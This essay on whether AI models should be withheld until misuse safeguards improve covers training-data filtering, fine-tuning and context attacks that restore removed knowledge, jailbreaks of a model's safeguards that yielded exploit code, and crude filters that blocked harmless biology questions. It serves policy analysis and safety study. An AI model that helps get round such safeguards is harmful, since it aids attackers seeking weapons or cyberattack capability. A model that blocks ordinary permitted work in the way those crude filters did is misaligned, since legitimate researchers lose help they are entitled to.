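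The researchers then tested the models on questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. The filtered models scored no better than chance when they couldn't compare the possible answers side by side. Filtering did not appear to lower their scores on general knowledge and common sense.

The filtered models were also hard to retrain. Existing protections typically fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning (a step is one adjustment of the weights), but the filtered models showed substantial resistance through 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid the rival protection the researchers tested.

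This is good evidence that "ineffective" is too strong a word for dataset filtering, but it doesn't show that the protection is permanent. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms, and that someone who can manage 100 can probably manage thousands. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips.

They think the real obstacle may be finding good material to train on. The creators of the benchmark they used reported spending over $200,000 to write and collect its specialist questions and texts. That figure isn't really comparable to the $200 in Clifford's example, which is the price of removing a model's refusals. Nobody knows how much an attacker would have to spend to teach a filtered model something dangerous.

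A more serious weakness is that a model can use information it never learned if somebody supplies it. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, made them much worse at using such passages. But no combination of defences withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the text. How much this matters depends on how easy the dangerous text is to find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can look it up may not gain much from having a model read it.

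The models were also small, had no training as chatbots, and were tested only on multiple-choice questions about a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering doesn't seem to work for every kind of harm. Models trained on data without toxic text can still produce it, presumably because producing offensive text takes no specialist knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that appear in only a small share of the training documents.

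### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI applied the idea to a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with around 3 trillion parameters. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before releasing the weights. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor.

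The removal clearly had some effect, lowering the new Kimi's score from 90.5% to 81% and doubling the share of the test it failed. But the previous Kimi scored 33%, so the removal reversed only about a sixth of the increase between the two models. Even after the removal, there is more reason to worry about the new model helping hackers than about the previous one.

Moonshot's method probably differed from that of *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data from the start. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model uses the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in its later training. If so, removing material from the later training couldn't erase what the base model had already learned about hacking.

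Hacking ability is probably also harder to remove by filtering training data than dangerous knowledge of biology. Much of the skill is ordinary programming, which is a large part of what people want from these models. Bengio's update gives the same example of a conflict between safety and usefulness, since strong coding abilities help with both legitimate work and cyberattacks. A developer can remove documents about particular attacks, but a model that is very good at finding software bugs may still work out many of those attacks.

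The 81% also applies to the model as Moonshot trained it. Someone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them on the kind of material the company removed, and may recover some or all of the missing 9.5 points.

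## Should dangerous models be held back until safeguards improve?

Clifford makes his argument about release in a few sentences near the end of the post. Written out in steps, it runs:

1. Future models may gain sufficiently dangerous capabilities.
2. Once they do, a single act of misuse could be catastrophic.
3. Developers can't rely on today's safeguards to prevent every such act.
4. So perhaps developers shouldn't release these models until the safeguards are better.

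Clifford calls the conclusion that dangerous models should be held back only "one possible implication". His favourable view of 2023's models rests largely on their limited capabilities. GPT-4, for example, made too many factual mistakes to be very good at cyberattacks. He also thinks better safeguards would help innovation as well as safety, since a model kept off the market by weak safeguards could be released sooner if they improved.

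Safeguards sometimes fail, but whether to hold back a model also depends on how much it adds to existing dangers and what everyone else would lose without it.

### How much danger a model adds

By 2026 Anthropic believed it had built a model with dangerous capabilities. It sells the model as Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and gives selected partners Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. GPT-4's limitations are therefore no longer much reason to discount this danger.

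The evidence on biology is less direct. Anthropic asked its models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Doctors use this virus to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help somebody design a dangerous one. The models beat specialised protein software, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. Still, shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and making a weapon would take much more than predicting a trait.

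The danger of a model depends on its "uplift", the help it gives a malicious person that they couldn't have got elsewhere. If a jailbroken model repeats what a search engine would have found, it adds hardly any danger, even though the safeguard has failed.

Clifford's argument differs from an ordinary complaint about imperfect filters because it claims that a single misuse could be catastrophic. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people a year seriously try to get a model's help with a biological weapon, and that the safeguards stop each of them with 99% probability. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one person gets through is about 63%. A safeguard that would be excellent at 99% effectiveness against phishing may therefore not be good enough for pathogens.

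Someone who gets a model's help still has to make the weapon, though. Anderljung and Hazell describe a 2021 experiment in which two researchers took an AI system for discovering drugs and reversed the setting that penalised toxic molecules. Within hours, the system, running on a 2015 MacBook, had listed over 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Somebody would still have had to make the chemicals, so Anderljung and Hazell think that measures outside AI, such as having chemical synthesis companies screen their orders, probably matter even more than restrictions on the model.

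If only one in 1,000 of the people who got past the safeguards could make and release a pathogen, the yearly chance of an attack would be about 0.1% rather than 63%. If an attack would kill a million people, that is still 1,000 expected deaths a year. Some of those attackers would have succeeded without the model, so the deaths they would cause don't count against releasing it.

### What everyone else loses

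Anderljung and Hazell's Misuse-Use Tradeoff gives a way to set this danger against the benefits. They multiply two ratios:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio measures how much more a restriction reduces the harm than the value. One passage in the text inverts this ratio, but the equation and the rest of the argument only work with misuse in the numerator. If the product of the two ratios is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than the legitimate value it removes.

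Withholding a model removes all the harm and all the value, so withholding has a Targetedness Ratio of 1 and is worth doing only if the total harm exceeds the total value. A filter that removes 95% of the harm and 1% of the value has a ratio of 95, and is worth using even if the total harm is only slightly more than a hundredth of the total value.

Clifford's conclusion is harder to justify than it looks, because the filter leaves only 5% of the harm and 99% of the value. Withholding the model then makes sense only if the original harm was at least about 20 times the original value. A sufficiently likely pandemic could meet that test, but it takes much more than showing that safeguards sometimes fail. Nobody knows these numbers for the cases that matter most.

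Users lose less from a temporary delay than from a permanent ban, since they go without the model only for the months before its release. The developer can also shorten the delay by accepting a cruder filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for a more precise filter would have kept it from everyone for weeks or months. In August the company retrained the filter, and the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests.

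The crude filter was mainly a problem for people who ask about biology, including many with a harmless question about a lab result. Researchers were still worse off after the update because Anthropic continued to divert requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Such work can look dangerous when it isn't. For example, scientists developing captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

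Holding back a model can also make people less safe. A model that finds software vulnerabilities helps the people who patch them, and academics can't look for flaws in a model they can't access.

### When somebody else releases the same model

Holding back a model achieves much less if people can download an equally capable one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) warns that safeguards on private models may eventually become obsolete if other developers train equally capable models without safeguards.

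The cost of training a model to a given level of ability has fallen quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 used. So one careful developer can't hold back a capability for long, and a government trying to do so would have to supervise more and more small organisations.

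Anderljung and Hazell reply that reducing the number of people who can cause harm is worthwhile even if some can get round the restriction. This seems right, especially since not everyone who is allowed to download a model can run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculate that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model locally takes at least eight specialised chips, costing about $200,000. But this barrier is fairly weak, because an attacker can rent the chips, and people have produced smaller versions of some models that run on a personal computer.

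Holding back a model mainly delays misuse. The case for doing so is strongest while the model is well ahead of anything people can download, and it weakens as others catch up.

Clifford's argument is also stronger for open-weight models, because releasing the weights is irreversible.

But open weights also have benefits, which Clifford acknowledges without listing. Bernardi and colleagues mention innovation, outside scrutiny, and less concentration of economic and decision-making power. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers can keep patient data there and doesn't have to worry about a supplier changing or withdrawing the model. Holding back the weights gives up these benefits even if the developer still offers the model through an API.

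### Using the time to adapt

Bernardi and colleagues think governments and companies put too much effort into controlling the most advanced AI and too little into preparing society for it. They group these preparations by when each takes effect. For example, a criminal might use AI to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, so the attack is more difficult to attempt (avoidance). It can train staff to recognise such emails and limit who can open sensitive files, so the attack is less likely to succeed (defence). It can keep false documents on its servers, so a successful thief gains less (remedy).

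Unlike safeguards, adaptation works no matter whose model the attacker uses. It can also make releasing a model less risky. If companies were much harder to hack, developers could put fewer restrictions on a model that is good at hacking.

However, Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and don't claim that any particular one works well. Adaptation also takes much longer for some threats than others. A software company can sometimes fix a bug in a day, but preparing hospitals and vaccine factories for an engineered pandemic takes years. This objection to holding models back is therefore also partly a reason to do so, provided that somebody uses the delay to prepare.

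### What counts as "sufficiently dangerous"

Clifford sets no threshold for danger, which is reasonable in a short post, but a developer can't apply his conclusion without one. The large developers have tried to set them in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on what they'll do when models reach certain abilities.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind decides whether a model needs safeguards. Researchers first identify realistic ways someone could use a model to cause severe harm. They then define how capable a model must be to make this possible, and tie that level to a score on a set of test tasks. If a model without safeguards scores below this threshold, the developer can argue that it is too weak to need them. If it scores above, the developer must add safeguards and test them.

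Either way, the developer can write up its reasoning as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. In an "inability" case, the main evidence is the low score. In a "red-teamed" case, it is that skilled testers failed to get past the safeguards. Real attackers may try much harder than the testers, so Shah and colleagues give the testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences or a weakened version of them.

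Shah and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the red-teamed case. Testing can show, for example, that a jailbreak takes an expert 30 hours, but nobody has a good way to turn that figure into a probability of catastrophe, which a developer needs to decide whether to hold the model back.

Thresholds are also imprecise. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model didn't cross the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it didn't build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI admits that such tests can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, so it added stronger safeguards and released the model in phases even though the model was below the threshold.

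Developers also need to judge how serious a failed safeguard is. After the events of June 2026, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks on four things: how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work it takes to turn them into a real attack, and how easily others could find them. This is better than treating all jailbreaks alike. But the companies drafting the scale with Anthropic include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which all sell AI and so have an interest in which jailbreaks count as serious.

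### Between full release and none

Clifford writes as though a developer can only release a model or withhold it. The several options in between substantially weaken the case for withholding a model from everyone.

The mildest safeguard is a usage policy, which lists prohibited uses and lets the developer limit or ban users who violate it. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers and found 127 different prohibitions. Twenty-six policies explicitly banned misinformation or disinformation, and only seven explicitly banned uses related to weapons. Developers rarely disclose how they enforce these rules. A policy gives a company legal grounds to act against a spammer, but it won't stop someone prepared to commit mass murder.

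In a staged release, the developer first gives access to a small, closely supervised group of users, then to larger groups as it gains confidence in the safeguards. Supervision gets harder as the number of users grows, which the Frontier Model Forum lists as the method's main limitation.

Know-your-customer checks establish who a user is before granting access. A developer might compare names against lists of known scammers, possible terrorists or organisations under trade restrictions, much as banks do. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that such checks are easier for companies that rent out computers for training AI, because their customers are large, identifiable and committed to long jobs. A company that sells access to a finished model receives huge numbers of small requests, many from other people's software. Blocking countries under sanctions is cheaper, but users can hide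 their location.

Developers can combine identity checks with vetted access, which gives approved users capabilities that the public doesn't get. Anderljung and Hazell had suggested such an approval process for researchers who need information about toxins. According to *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic uses vetted access for the successors of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which, like their predecessors, are a single model. Anyone can use Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, but only approved security professionals can get the version that will help exploit them. Life scientists have a separate programme, which Anthropic developed with the US government. Anthropic expanded the security programme to three levels of access in October 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

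Vetted access is much better targeted than withholding the model, since it gives the riskiest abilities to the people with the best reasons to want them. But someone has to decide who qualifies. At the launch of Mythos 5.1, only certain US organisations had access, which excluded many competent defenders elsewhere. It also depends on the developer keeping the weights private.

### Restrictions in 2025 and 2026

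In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first of its models with what it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. The company could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it hadn't established this. It added classifiers to guard against help with such weapons and tightened its security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic was responding to the danger Clifford describes, but it released the model with better safeguards instead of waiting.

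The closest match to his proposal came in April 2026, when Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of its large increase in capabilities. It gave the model to a group of companies and other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, to help them secure important software. Anthropic said that before releasing such models more widely, it needed safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. The programmer Simon Willison, who wasn't one of the partners, thought the risks were credible and called the extra time for defenders "a reasonable trade-off".

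Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic judged its safeguards good enough and launched Fable 5. In the month before, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. Outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although Britain's AISI had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thought it probably couldn't rule out such jailbreaks, so it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch attackers first. It therefore waited for safeguards to improve, as Clifford suggested, but not for them to become wholly reliable, which might never have happened.

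Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable or Mythos (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. With better know-your-customer checks, it could have kept serving its American customers.

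The government's reason is harder to establish. The legal website Just Security noted that the government had published neither the order nor the reason for it. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details. According to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order*, an administration official told Axios that the department had acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. Anthropic later said that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, and that the model had then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. The order therefore seems to have been about misuse, though most of the details come from Anthropic, the company it affected.

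Recalling the model over this jailbreak looks like a weak application of Clifford's argument. Anthropic reports that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks, and that every model it tried could write the code. If so, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what a hacker could already do. Anthropic also argued that recalling models over such a narrow flaw would stop nearly all new releases across the industry, which is probably true if any jailbreak is enough to justify a recall.

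The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

Meanwhile OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the first group of around 20 companies. Misuse was again the reported concern. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), the administration wanted intelligence agencies to look for threats before malicious actors and hostile governments could use the model. Unlike in Anthropic's case, nobody was reported to have broken the safeguards. OpenAI complied but objected to making such approval routine,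 arguing that it kept the best tools from ordinary users and from people defending against cyberattacks.

The government lifted these restrictions in early July after its own tests, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Clifford had expected that better safeguards would prevent delays. OpenAI described GPT-5.6's safeguards as its most robust yet, but they didn't prevent this delay. The government and the companies still hadn't agreed on a standard for release at the time.
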